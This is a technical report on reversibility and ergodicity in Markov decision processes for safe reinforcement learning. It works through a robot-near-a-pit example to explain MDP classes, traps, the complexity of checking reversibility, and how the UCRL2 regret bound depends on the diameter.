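# Reversibility, ergodicity and irreversible actions in formal models of safe learning

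## What is a Markov decision process, and when can an agent not go back?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trying actions and observing the rewards that follow. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent's actions move it from one state to another. In some MDPs, the agent can return to any state it has left, whatever it has done since. In others, some actions permanently cut the agent off from states it could reach before. This difference matters for safety because an agent that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and in the second kind of MDP it may be unable to undo them.

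### States, actions and a robot near a pit

*Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) lists five components of a Markov decision process (MDP): decision epochs, states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each epoch, or time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

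That restriction gives "going back" a stricter meaning than it has in ordinary speech. If an old event still affects what can happen next, the state has to include it. For example, if a robot has broken its arm since yesterday, returning to the same spot does not return it to yesterday's state.

A robot can move along a line of three places, Home, Field and Ledge, or stay where it is. It works in Field, so it earns 1 for each step it begins there and 0 for every other step. A Pit lies beside the path from Ledge back to Field.

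| State | Action | What happens | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay, or go to Field | the robot does so | 0 |
| Field | stay, or go to Home or Ledge | the robot does so | 1 |
| Ledge | stay | the robot stays | 0 |
| Ledge | go to Field | Field with probability 0.9, Pit with probability 0.1 | 0 |
| Pit (first version) | wait | Pit for ever | 0 |
| Pit (rescue variant) | wait | Home with probability 0.01, otherwise Pit | 0 |

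A robot that knew this table would never go to Ledge, since nothing there gives a reward. But a learner starts without the table. As far as it knows, Ledge might give ten times the reward of Field, and without outside information it can find out only by going there. Walking out to Ledge is harmless, but coming back is dangerous. So in the first version, the robot's last chance to guarantee that it keeps access to Field comes before it steps onto Ledge, one move before it could fall. Once on Ledge, it can either stay and get no reward or try to return, with a one-in-ten chance of losing Field for good.

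### Policies and Markov chains

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Fixing a policy removes the choices from an MDP and leaves a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with set probabilities.

In the first version, if the policy keeps moving the robot back and forth between Field and Ledge, each round trip ends in Pit with probability 0.1. The chance of surviving n trips is therefore 0.9ⁿ, or about 35 percent for ten trips and half a percent for fifty. The robot falls, on average, 20 steps after it first reaches Field. Pit is an absorbing state, meaning that the chain never leaves it after entering. Home, Field and Ledge are transient states, which the chain visits only a finite number of times.

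The shuttling robot's eventual fall is an instance of a general theorem. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves that a chain with finitely many states reaches an absorbing state with probability 1 if every state has some path to one. Let m be a number of steps in which the chain can reach an absorbing state from any state, and let p be the largest probability, over all starting states, of not reaching one in m steps. Since p is below 1, the chance of not having reached one is at most p after m steps, p² after 2m steps, and so on towards zero. For the shuttling robot, m is 3 (the distance from Home to Pit) and p is 0.9. The theorem holds even if the risk at every step is small, as long as an absorbing state can still be reached.

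With the rescue, the robot following the same shuttling policy falls, waits, returns to Home and starts again. All four states are now recurrent, meaning that the chain comes back to each of them again and again. Together they form a recurrent class, a set of states that the chain never leaves once inside and within which it keeps returning to every state. Shuttling is still a bad policy. It earns only about 0.08 reward per step, because an average cycle lasts 121 steps, of which the robot spends 100 in Pit and only 10 in Field.

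These labels apply to the chain, so they can change with the policy. If the robot instead goes to Field and stays there, Field becomes absorbing too, but the robot could leave under a different policy. In the first version, Pit is absorbing under every policy. An agent "cannot go back" when, as with Pit, the environment prevents it from returning whatever policy it follows.

### Adding up rewards

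Whether a fall counts as a disaster depends partly on how rewards are added up over time. One common method, discounting, multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

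The other method takes the average reward per step over an endless run. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) explains that this average weights the reward in each state by the fraction of time the policy spends there. A transient state has weight zero, so a period of low reward that ends and never recurs does not affect the average, however long it lasts.

The two methods treat the robot's fall differently. Suppose that the robot always acts optimally. Without a rescue, starting in Pit is worth nothing under either method. With the rescue, and γ = 0.9, starting in Pit is worth about 7 percent as much as starting in Field. The figure rises to 49 percent at γ = 0.99 and 91 percent at γ = 0.999. It is 100 percent under average reward, because the robot eventually gets home and can work in Field from then on. A robot that discounts strongly therefore has little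 reason to distinguish a permanent loss from one that lasts about a hundred steps. A delay of that length doesn't affect average reward at all.

A further complication is that both methods usually take an expected value, an average over everything that might happen. If the robot in the first version makes one trip to Ledge, tries to return, and then settles in Field if it gets there, its expected long-run reward is 0.9 per step. But no single robot gets 0.9, because each has a 90% chance of getting 1 and a 10% chance of getting 0.

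Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, base their argument on this gap between the average over many runs and the average along one long run. They call a reward process ergodic when the two averages agree. This definition applies to rewards under a fixed policy, not to the MDP as a whole. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 percent chance per trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total by its 112th trip and continues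 to earn points.

Baumann and colleagues point out that switching to average reward does not remove the gap in general, because the usual definition still averages over possible runs. It does give the right answer for the delivery robot, because permanent destruction reduces the direct route's long-run average reward to zero.

### Regret, and what one fall costs

Regret measures what a learner loses by not knowing the environment in advance. Bartlett and Tewari, in *REGAL*, define it after T steps as

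Regret(T) = λ\*T − R(T),

where λ\* is the best achievable average reward per step and R(T) is the total reward that the learner can expect to collect in that time. Some regret is unavoidable, since a learner has to find things out. What matters is how it grows. If regret grows more slowly than T, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the learner ends up doing about as well as if it had known the environment from the start. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner never catches up.

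Suppose a robot in Field makes a single trip to Ledge and back. It loses one step's reward on Ledge. If it falls, it waits an average of 100 steps for rescue and spends one more at Home, so it loses another 101 units of reward. It falls one time in ten, so the trip loses an average of 1 + 0.1 × 101, or about 11 units. That is a large loss for one look at Ledge, but it stays near 11 whether the robot then runs for ten thousand steps or ten million, and the robot can use what it learns for all of them.

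Without the rescue, the same excursion loses the robot 1 plus a tenth of everything it would have earned afterwards, which is about 101 in a life of a thousand steps and about 100,000 in a life of a million. The loss grows in proportion to the length of the life, and after a fall nothing the robot learns can reduce it. The first version contains a permanent mistake because the robot can never reach Field after a fall, whereas in the variant with the rescue a fall only delays it.

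In the first version, which has no rescue, the best average reward also depends on where the agent starts. It is 1 from Home or Field, 0.9 from Ledge and 0 from Pit, so "the best achievable" is undefined without a starting state. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, a standard work on the subject, covers MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other, so the best average is the same from every starting state. This is also true of the rescue variant, where the best average is always 1.

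One can also compare the learner with a reference policy in two ways. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts both from the same state and lets each follow its own trajectory. By that standard, a robot in the inescapable state Pit earns 1 less than the reference policy at every step. Other work evaluates the reference policy only in the states that the learner reached. Every policy earns zero in Pit, so by that standard the robot incurs no regret from the moment it lands there. A guarantee of low regret can therefore mean very different things for safety, depending on which comparison it uses.

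### Episodes, resets and a single life

Much reinforcement learning avoids the problem by restarting the agent. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes the episodic setting as a series of separate trials, each starting from a randomly drawn state and ending after a finite time. In the continuing setting, the agent has a single uninterrupted stream of experience. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this single-lifetime setting in some sense the default in the theory, though benchmark tasks of the time used it less often.

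Theorists commonly model the end of an episode as a terminal state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward, which describes Pit exactly. The end of a game differs from the destruction of a robot only in whether someone starts a new episode afterward. If an experimenter puts the robot back at Home every 100 steps, a robot that falls into Pit and can't get out by itself loses fewer than 100 steps of reward, and the next episode is unaffected.

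Resetting an agent takes almost no effort in a simulator. Nguyen and Cheng (2023) stress in *Provable Reset-free Reinforcement Learning by No-Regret Reduction* that outside a simulator, it usually takes a person. A robot learning to walk will fall, and someone has to stand it up again. A robot arm learning to stack blocks may knock one off the table and out of its reach. Without help, such a machine can remain stuck in a state where it can learn nothing more about its task. Some outcomes can't be reset even with a person's help, such as a crash that has killed a passenger.

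An agent that can always recover may also fail to learn well without resets. *Leave no Trace* (2017) tested a simulated task of catching a ball in a cup, which is completely reversible because the ball can always swing back. An agent that kept practising without outside resets did not learn to catch the ball, but one that also learned a second policy for returning to the start did. The 2025 study of soft actor-critic, a later and widely used method for continuous control, found that learning could still fail when only the resets after a fixed time were removed and those after a fall were kept. The study did not cover learning without resets after a fall, which it described as much harder and perhaps impossible with the original reward functions.

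The settings that matter most for safety are those without resets. Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can make up for any error later. They object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. They use "catastrophe" to mean an error that nobody can repair, as does *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), so a catastrophe is permanent by definition. The robot's hundred steps in a Pit with a rescue would not qualify, and neither would a hundred years there if the rescue eventually put everything back. But many irreversible events, such as eating a meal, are harmless.

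## When is an environment ergodic, communicating or reversible?

Whether an agent can return to an earlier state depends only on the transitions, so theorists sort MDPs into classes without using the rewards. The classes are easy to confuse, partly because authors use "ergodic" for two of them. The definitions below assume that the MDP has finitely many states and actions, and that a policy always takes the same action in the same state.

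### Five classes of MDP

Bartlett and Tewari define four of the classes. The fifth, multichain, follows Feinberg and Yang, in *Polynomial Classification Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*.

- An MDP is *ergodic* if every policy makes all the states one recurrent class. Whatever the agent does, it keeps visiting every state.
- It is *unichain* if every policy produces exactly one recurrent class, perhaps with some transient states besides.
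- It is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second.
- It is *weakly communicating* if its states split into two sets. Within one set, the agent can get from any state to any other. The other set, which may be empty, contains only states that are transient under every policy.
- It is *multichain* if at least one policy produces two or more recurrent classes. Multichain is therefore just the opposite of unichain.

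Ergodic and unichain MDPs must meet a condition under every policy, while a communicating MDP needs only one policy for each pair of states that can lead from the first to the second. A communicating MDP therefore stays communicating when the agent gains a new action that leads only to existing states, however risky that action is. But even a new option to stand still can make an ergodic MDP non-ergodic.

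A few tiny MDPs, with states A, B and sometimes C, are enough to separate the classes.

| Example | Available moves | Ergodic | Unichain | Communicating | Weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced swap | A goes to B; B goes to A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One rest stop | A stays or goes to B; B goes to A | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Free choice | A and B each stay or go to the other | no | no | yes | yes |
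| Forced departure | A goes to B; B stays | no | yes | no | yes |
| Departure, then free choice | C goes to A; A and B each stay or go to the other | no | no | no | yes |
| One-way door | A stays or goes to B; B stays | no | no | no | no |

Every ergodic MDP is both unichain and communicating. The One rest stop example is also unichain and communicating, but it is not ergodic, because a policy that stays in A never visits B again. The Free choice and Forced departure examples show that neither the unichain class nor the communicating class contains the other. Both classes lie inside the weakly communicating class.

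Communicating MDPs are weakly communicating because the set of transient states can be empty. Unichain MDPs are also weakly communicating, which can be proved by contraposition. If an MDP is not weakly communicating, it has two states i and j such that the agent can keep revisiting either one under some policy, but can never get from i to j. If a policy keeps returning to i, none of the states it keeps visiting can lead to j, or i would lead there too. If another policy keeps returning to j, all the states it keeps visiting lead to j, so the two sets of states don't overlap. A single policy can therefore follow the first policy in the first set and the second policy in the second set. This combined policy has two recurrent classes, so the MDP is multichain.

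One-way door differs from Forced departure only by adding an action that lets the agent stay in A. In both, an agent that leaves A can never return. But in Forced departure the agent will leave A whatever it does, so leaving can't be a mistake. A weakly communicating MDP can contain moves that the agent cannot undo, as long as the agent could not have postponed them forever.

A multichain environment isn't necessarily dangerous. Free choice is multichain because a policy that stays put in both states has two recurrent classes, but an agent in it can always reach either state. Some papers also use "multichain" to mean only that they make no assumption about which states the agent can reach.

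### Two meanings of "ergodic"

The strict definition above is the one in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). Baumann and colleagues also adopt it, and remark that it is quite restrictive. It is awkward for safety because no policy can permanently avoid a dangerous state. For example, imagine that at every step of the rescue variant, whatever the robot does, a gust of wind has a 1 percent chance of setting it down at one of the four places at random. The MDP is now ergodic, since every policy reaches every place again and again, including Pit. The robot will therefore always get out of Pit, but it will also keep returning there.

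Papers on safe exploration usually use "ergodic" in a weaker sense. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state can be reached from any other by following a suitable policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, use the word in the same way but add that the agent must reach the state with probability 1. They conclude that an agent in such an environment can recover from every mistake. Both papers describe what this report calls a communicating MDP.

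In a finite communicating MDP, the "probability 1" condition holds automatically. Suppose the agent always takes the next step on a shortest route to its target, and starts again from wherever it lands if chance throws it off course. By the same reasoning as for absorbing chains, it reaches the target with probability 1. This argument requires a route to the target from every state, including those where a failed attempt can end. In the robot's first version, Ledge has a route to Field, but a failed attempt can end in Pit, which has no route there.

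Moldovan and Abbeel's formal condition is also stricter than their informal one. Their agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. A single return policy has to succeed with probability 1 under that belief. The condition can fail even if each possible MDP has its own return policy, because the agent may not be able to tell which one to use.

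The meaning of "real environments are not ergodic" depends on the definition of ergodic. Under the strict definition, the claim is close to trivial, because any machine that can stand still forever in either of two places is a counterexample to ergodicity. Under the looser definition, it means that some machines can break beyond repair, which is what Moldovan and Abbeel want to claim about helicopters and Cohen and colleagues about agents in general. The definition also matters for theorems, since a result proved for every communicating MDP covers all strictly ergodic ones, but a result proved only for strictly ergodic MDPs does not cover even the robot with a rescue.

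Baumann and colleagues use "ergodic" in two other senses, both of which apply only after the policy is fixed. The first describes Markov chains, which they also require to be aperiodic. Forced swap is ergodic as an MDP, but its Markov chain is not ergodic in this sense because it alternates for ever between A and B. The second describes reward processes and is a separate property.

### Where the robot fits, and how long its way back is

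Without a rescue, the robot's MDP is not even weakly communicating. The robot can stay in Home forever, so Home isn't transient under every policy, and no policy leads from Pit to Home. The MDP is the One-way door with extra states and some randomness added.

The rescue makes the environment communicating, because the robot can now get from any of the four places to any other. The environment is still not ergodic, because a robot that stays in Field never returns to the other three. It isn't unichain either, because under a policy of staying wherever possible, Home, Field and Ledge are three separate recurrent classes. Removing every option to stay would make it unichain but still not ergodic, because the robot could shuttle between Home and Field and never revisit Ledge.

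All this holds whether a rescue takes a hundred steps on average or a hundred million. The diameter measures the difference. Bartlett and Tewari, who take the measure from Peter Auer and colleagues, write it as

D = max over s₁ ≠ s₂ of min over π of T(s₁ → s₂ under π),

where T is the expected number of steps that policy π needs to get from s₁ to s₂. One finds the fastest policy for each pair of states, and then takes the slowest pair. For the rescue variant the fastest times are:

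| From | To Home | To Field | To Ledge | To Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | – | 1 | 2 | 21 |
| Field | 1 | – | 1 | 20 |
| Ledge | 11.9 | 11.1 | – | 19 |
| Pit | 100 | 101 | 102 | – |

For the bottom row, a rescue takes 100 steps on average and leaves the robot at Home, one step from Field and two from Ledge. The robot gets from Ledge to Field in one step unless it falls, which happens one time in ten and adds another 101 steps on average, so the expected time is 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11.1. If the robot is trying to reach Pit from Ledge, the expected time x satisfies x = 1 + 0.9(1 + x), because nine attempts in ten put it in Field and it needs one more step to walk back. So x = 19. The diameter is the largest entry in the table, 102, for the trip from Pit to Ledge.

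When the rescue probability q is positive but below about one in twenty, the diameter is 1/q + 2, which is 1,000,002 steps if q is one in a million. The MDP is communicating for every positive q, and at q = 0 the diameter is infinite. The label "communicating" is a crude guide for a robot with a battery because it changes only at q = 0, which is one reason why regret bounds for communicating MDPs contain the diameter.

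Bartlett and Tewari compare D with other diameters, one of which separates the two meanings of "ergodic". It uses the slowest policy for each pair of states instead of the fastest. In a finite MDP, this diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is ergodic in the strict sense, whereas D is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating. Their own proposal, the one-way diameter, counts only journeys to the most valuable state to start from. For the robot, that state is Field, so the one-way diameter is 101 and the journey from Pit to Ledge is not counted.

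### Undoing a single action

These classes describe whole environments. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, have also asked whether individual actions can be undone. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) asked how an agent that has carried out some actions can act to return to the state it was in just before them. The answer separates what the agent can undo from what they call committed choices.

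The strictest version of reversibility requires a single inverse action. Going from Home to Field has one, since the robot can go straight back. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the plan for undoing an action has one step.

More generally, the agent may reverse an action with any plan that restores the old state. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, give the example of a truck on one-way roads. If the road from A to B is one-way, no single action undoes the drive, but the truck may be able to return through C. An action is *universally* reversible if it can be undone in every state where it is possible, and *uniformly* reversible if one fixed plan undoes it in all the states under consideration.

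An action that erases information can be reversible in every state even though no single plan reverses it in all of them. Suppose that an agent can press "off" whether or not a lamp is lit. If the agent remembers the lamp's earlier state, it can restore it by switching the lamp back on if it was lit and doing nothing if it was dark, so the action is reversible in both states. But no fixed plan restores both, because the lamp is off after the press either way. Eiter, Erdem and Faber pointed out in *On Reversing Actions* that undoing an action differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally doesn't know which state it has to get back to.

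Chrpa and colleagues prove a simple test for universal and uniform reversibility, the strongest combination. It applies to actions that change only variables mentioned in their preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can act. Such an action is universally and uniformly reversible exactly when some plan undoes it using only those variables. If the truck may enter a town only when the town is free, the detour through C fails the test because the precondition for driving from A to B does not mention whether C is free, so the detour works in some states but not others. In an MDP, the return policy may depend on which state the agent wants to restore, so non-uniform reversibility is what matters there.

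When outcomes are random, reversibility can take a still weaker form. Med and colleagues call an action weakly reversible if the agent might be able to undo each of its outcomes, and strongly reversible if the agent is guaranteed to do so eventually. In their example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and a broken window can't be repaired, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window closes safely once the door is shut, the agent can close the door first, trying again whenever it fails to shut, and airing becomes strongly reversible even though the action itself is the same.

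We can quantify "might" by requiring a return with probability at least p. The robot's walk from Field to Ledge is reversible with p = 0.9 in the first version and p = 1 in the rescue variant. Moldovan and Abbeel apply such a threshold, δ, to policies instead of actions. A policy is δ-safe if an agent that stops following it at a given, possibly random, time can still reach its home state with probability at least δ. Over a long run, this is more useful than a probability for each action because the risks of single trips accumulate, as they did for the shuttling robot.

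### From reversible actions to communicating environments

If an agent in a finite deterministic MDP can undo every single transition, it can also get back from any series of them, so the states reachable from its start s₀ form a communicating MDP. Let s be any state reachable from s₀, by a path s₀, s₁, …, sₖ = s. By assumption, some plan leads from sₖ back to sₖ₋₁, another from sₖ₋₁ to sₖ₋₂, and so on. Carrying out these plans in order takes the agent from s to s₀. From s₀ it can reach any other reachable state t, so it can get from s to t.

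The restriction to reachable states is necessary. An MDP can consist of two disconnected sets of states, within each of which the agent can undo every move. The MDP as a whole is then not communicating, though this makes no difference to an agent that starts in one of the sets. The proof also gives only a loose bound on how long the return takes. In a ring of 1,000 states joined by one-way transitions, undoing one move takes 999 more.

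The same conclusion holds when transitions are random, provided that after every possible outcome of every action the agent has a nonzero chance of returning to the state it left. Each reachable state then has a route to every other, and by the argument about repeated attempts, the agent can return with probability 1. So if the best chance of undoing some action is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent must be at risk of another transition that it cannot undo at all. For the robot's walk to Ledge, that transition is the fall into Pit.

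These properties have little to do with the *time-reversible* Markov chains of probability theory. A chain in its long-run equilibrium is time-reversible if πᵢPᵢⱼ = πⱼPⱼᵢ for every pair of states, where πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state i and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j. Such a chain looks statistically the same run forwards or backwards. A robot that circles clockwise through three rooms can undo each move with two more, but its chain is not time-reversible, because run backwards it circles counterclockwise. A robot that has settled at the bottom of an inescapable Pit cannot undo its fall, but its chain is time-reversible because it always stays in the same state.

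### Traps

The properties discussed so far do not depend on rewards, but whether a state is a trap does. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a trap as a state after which regret must grow in proportion to time. Its example is the One-way door with rewards added. The agent earns 1 per step while it stays in A, and 0 per step forever after it moves to B.

Kosoy's formal version starts from V(s, γ), the best discounted value that the agent can obtain from state s, multiplied by 1 − γ so that a steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1. As γ tends to 1, this approaches a limit V⁰(s), from which the effect of any temporary delay has vanished. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the corresponding limit when the agent first takes action a and then acts optimally. It equals the expected V⁰ of the next state. The set

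A⁰(s) = the actions a that maximize Q⁰(s, a)

contains the actions that keep the long-run value intact. Any other action gives some of it up.

In the first version of the robot example, V⁰ equals the best average reward from each place: 1 in Home and Field, 0.9 on Ledge and 0 in Pit. In Field, staying or going Home keeps the value at 1, while walking to Ledge lowers it to 0.9, so A⁰ excludes the walk. On Ledge, trying to return has Q⁰ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as staying, so both actions belong to A⁰. The attempt is included despite its 0.1 chance of ending in Pit because A⁰ is based on expected value, which already fell by 0.1 when the robot stepped onto Ledge. Staying preserves the value only because the robot could still leave later; if it never does, it earns nothing. In the rescue variant, V⁰ is 1 everywhere, so every action is in A⁰ and there are no traps.

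An action that the agent can surely undo never leads into a trap, whatever the rewards are. To see this, suppose that an action takes the agent from s to s′, and that from s′ it can get back to s with probability at least p. If rewards are never negative, then

V⁰(s′) ≥ p × V⁰(s),

because the agent can try to return, carry on optimally if it succeeds, and get at least zero if it doesn't. With p = 1 nothing is lost in the long run. With p = 0.9 at most a tenth is lost, and the robot on Ledge loses exactly that.

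The converse fails, because an irreversible move need not be a trap. If we swap the rewards of the One-way door, so that A earns 0 and B earns 1, going to B is still irreversible but is now the best thing the agent can do. With the two rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, B would be a trap half the time. Baumann and colleagues make the related point that, for good long-run performance, it is enough that the agent can leave every state and reach the recurrent class of the optimal policy, even if it can't return to where it was.

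Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, connects traps to weak communication. In a weakly communicating MDP, the best long-run average is the same from every starting state whatever the rewards are, so there can be no traps. In any other MDP, it differs between starting states for a non-negligible set of reward functions (formally, a set of positive measure). Tsitsiklis concludes that weak communication is the most general condition for a constant best average that can be stated without calculating the averages.

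That does not mean MDPs outside the class usually have traps under the rewards people write down. For example, suppose the rescued robot has an odometer that counts its moves up to a million, and the reading is part of the state. The robot can stay in Field forever with the odometer at 5, but once the odometer reads 6, no policy can return it to 5, so the MDP is no longer weakly communicating. If the reward does not depend on the odometer, the robot can still earn 1 per step in the long run from every state. So whether an environment counts as reversible depends on how much detail its designer puts into the state, and whether it has traps depends on which of those details affect the reward.

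### What it costs to check

Checking whether an MDP is communicating is easy given a complete table of its transition probabilities. One method draws an arrow from one state to another whenever some action has a positive chance of making that move, then uses a standard graph search to check whether every state leads to every other. Drawing the arrows takes time proportional to the size of the table. The robot's table has 32 probabilities, covering 8 state-action pairs. Feinberg and Yang credit Lodewijk Kallenberg with polynomial algorithms (whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) for checking whether an MDP is ergodic, communicating or weakly communicating.

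An MDP is ergodic when there is no state that the agent can avoid with certainty, wherever it starts. The arrows alone are not enough to check this. Feinberg and Yang give a procedure for finding the states from which a given state can be avoided. For Pit, it deletes every action that risks landing there, then treats any state with no actions left as equally bad, and repeats until nothing changes. Here the first round deletes the attempt to return from Ledge, and the procedure then stops because the robot can still stand on Ledge forever. Pit is therefore avoidable from all three other places, so this MDP is not ergodic.

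The unichain condition is much harder to check. The robot has only 12 deterministic policies, but an MDP with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰, and Tsitsiklis proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can check the condition for every MDP unless P = NP. The proof translates 3-satisfiability into an MDP. In 3-satisfiability, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x is true or y is false or z is true". The MDP has two hubs, a and b. Each variable has a "true" state and a "false" state, and from each of these the policy chooses whether to continue to a or to b. The hubs stay in separate recurrent classes only if, for every variable, one of the two states leads to a and the other to b, which amounts to choosing a truth value. From a, the process can also move at random to a state for each clause,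 where the policy picks one of the clause's three terms and goes to the matching state. It avoids b only if that term is true under the assignment. So a policy with two recurrent classes exists exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

Feinberg and Yang use two four-state MDPs with the same possible one-step transitions to show that these transitions alone don't determine whether every policy has a single recurrent class. In the first MDP, each state has three actions, which lead with certainty to the three other states. In the second, each action leads to two of the three other states with probability one half each. A policy in the first MDP can pair the states off into two separate loops, but every recurrent class in the second contains at least three of the four states, so no policy can have two.

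A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a deterministic MDP is multichain. Every policy in such an MDP eventually follows a cycle, so the MDP is multichain exactly when its graph has two cycles with no state in common. Some MDPs with randomness are also easy to check. An MDP is multichain if at least two states each have an action that keeps the agent there with certainty, and the robot example has three such states.

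Planning researchers report that checking whether an agent can undo an action is much harder than the graph search suggests. Chrpa and colleagues classify the problem, in its usual settings, as PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. The graph search is easy when the states are listed, but planners describe states by variables, and a few lines describing fifty on-off switches produce about 10¹⁵ states. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, consider even more compact descriptions, with general rules such as "load any package into any truck". The fully general problem is then undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly. With a fixed set of objects, it is decidable but needs exponential memory. If one plan must work in every state, the problem is back in PSPACE,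 and it is NP-complete if the plan must also have polynomial length.

These procedures all start from a known model, which a learner doesn't have. Even a robot that has already fallen cannot quickly tell the two versions of Pit apart, because if the rescue exists, there is still a 37 percent chance that it hasn't come after a hundred steps.

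## Why do standard learning guarantees assume that mistakes can be recovered from?

A learner cannot avoid all mistakes, so a regret guarantee has to limit the total reward lost to them, and its proof needs a limit on the loss from each mistake. Most standard results get that limit by assuming that the agent can return to the states where it was collecting high reward. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents the algorithm UCRL2, which is a good example because many later algorithms are variations on it.

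### How UCRL2 learns

UCRL2 applies optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means the agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding world consistent with its data. The agent then either does well because that world is real, or collects data showing that it isn't.

The algorithm is given the possible states and actions and the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards themselves. It works in rounds, which the paper calls episodes, although nothing resets the agent between them. Each round has four steps.

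1. For every pair of a state and an action, the algorithm computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It draws a confidence region around these estimates. If the agent has tried the pair N times by step t, the region contains every mean reward within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed average. It also contains every list of transition probabilities that differs from the observed frequencies by at most √(14S ln(2At/δ) / N) in total. S is the number of states, A the number of actions per state, and δ the error probability that the designer accepts. An MDP is plausible if all its rewards and probabilities lie inside these regions.
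3. Among the plausible MDPs, the algorithm finds the most favourable one, which has the highest achievable average reward, and a policy that comes very close to achieving it.
4. The agent follows this policy until it has used some state-action pair as often in the current round as in all earlier rounds together. Its count for that pair has then doubled, and a new round begins.

Although there are infinitely many MDPs to consider, the third step needs only a small change to value iteration, a standard method that computes the best total reward over one step, then two steps, and so on. At each stage, the planner chooses both an action and the transition probabilities that give the highest value. It finds these probabilities by moving as much probability as the region allows to the state with the highest value so far, and taking it from the states with the lowest.

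The doubling rule stops the agent from changing plans too often, which matters because each change can leave it in a bad state for the new plan. The agent makes one plan per round, and T steps contain at most SA log₂(8T/SA) rounds. The robot has eight state-action pairs (SA = 8), so it makes at most 159 plans in a million steps.

### What a misjudged transition can cost

With high probability, the true MDP is among the plausible ones. The most favourable plausible MDP then has an optimal average reward at least as high as the true one, so the agent's regret is at most the difference between the reward it expects under this optimistic model and the reward it gets. An error in estimating a reward adds only its own size to this difference. An error in estimating transitions can add much more, because the agent ends up in a different state from the one it planned for.

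How much more depends on how far the values of two states can differ. Let u(s) be the most total reward that the agent can expect in i steps from state s, according to the optimistic planner. Jaksch and colleagues prove that

max u(s) − min u(s) ≤ D,

where D is the diameter, the longest of the fastest expected travel times between two states. Suppose instead that state s″ were worth over D more than state s′. An agent in s′ could first travel to s″, which takes at most D steps on average, and then follow the best plan from there. It would miss at most D rewards of at most 1 each, so s′ would be worth at least u(s″) − D, which contradicts the supposition. The planner can count on this route because the true transitions are among those it may choose from.

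The argument depends on the agent being able to return. In the rescue variant, Pit is worth 101 less than Field over a long run, just under the diameter of 102. Without the rescue, the difference grows for as long as the run continues, so it has no fixed bound.

The rest of the proof adds up the errors. If all values lie within D/2 of their midpoint, an error of total size e in the transition probabilities changes the expected value of the next state by at most eD/2. For a pair that the agent has tried N times, e is of order √(S/N). Over T steps, the sum of 1/√N is largest when the agent spreads its tries evenly over all SA pairs, and it is then of order √(SAT). Multiplying D, √S and √(SAT) gives DS√(AT). In full, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

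Regret(T) ≤ 34 DS√(AT ln(T/δ)).

For the robot with a rescue, D = 102, S = 4 and A = 2. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, the bound divided by T is about 0.58 at a million steps and 0.06 at a hundred million. No learner can lose more than 1 per step in expectation, so the bound is informative only when it is below T, which happens after about D²S²A steps. This number grows quickly as rescues become rarer.

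| Chance of rescue per step | Diameter | Bound divided by T, at 100 million steps | Steps before the bound falls below T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.06 | 333,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,002 | 5.7 | 3.2 billion |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,002 | 566 | 32 trillion |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | never |

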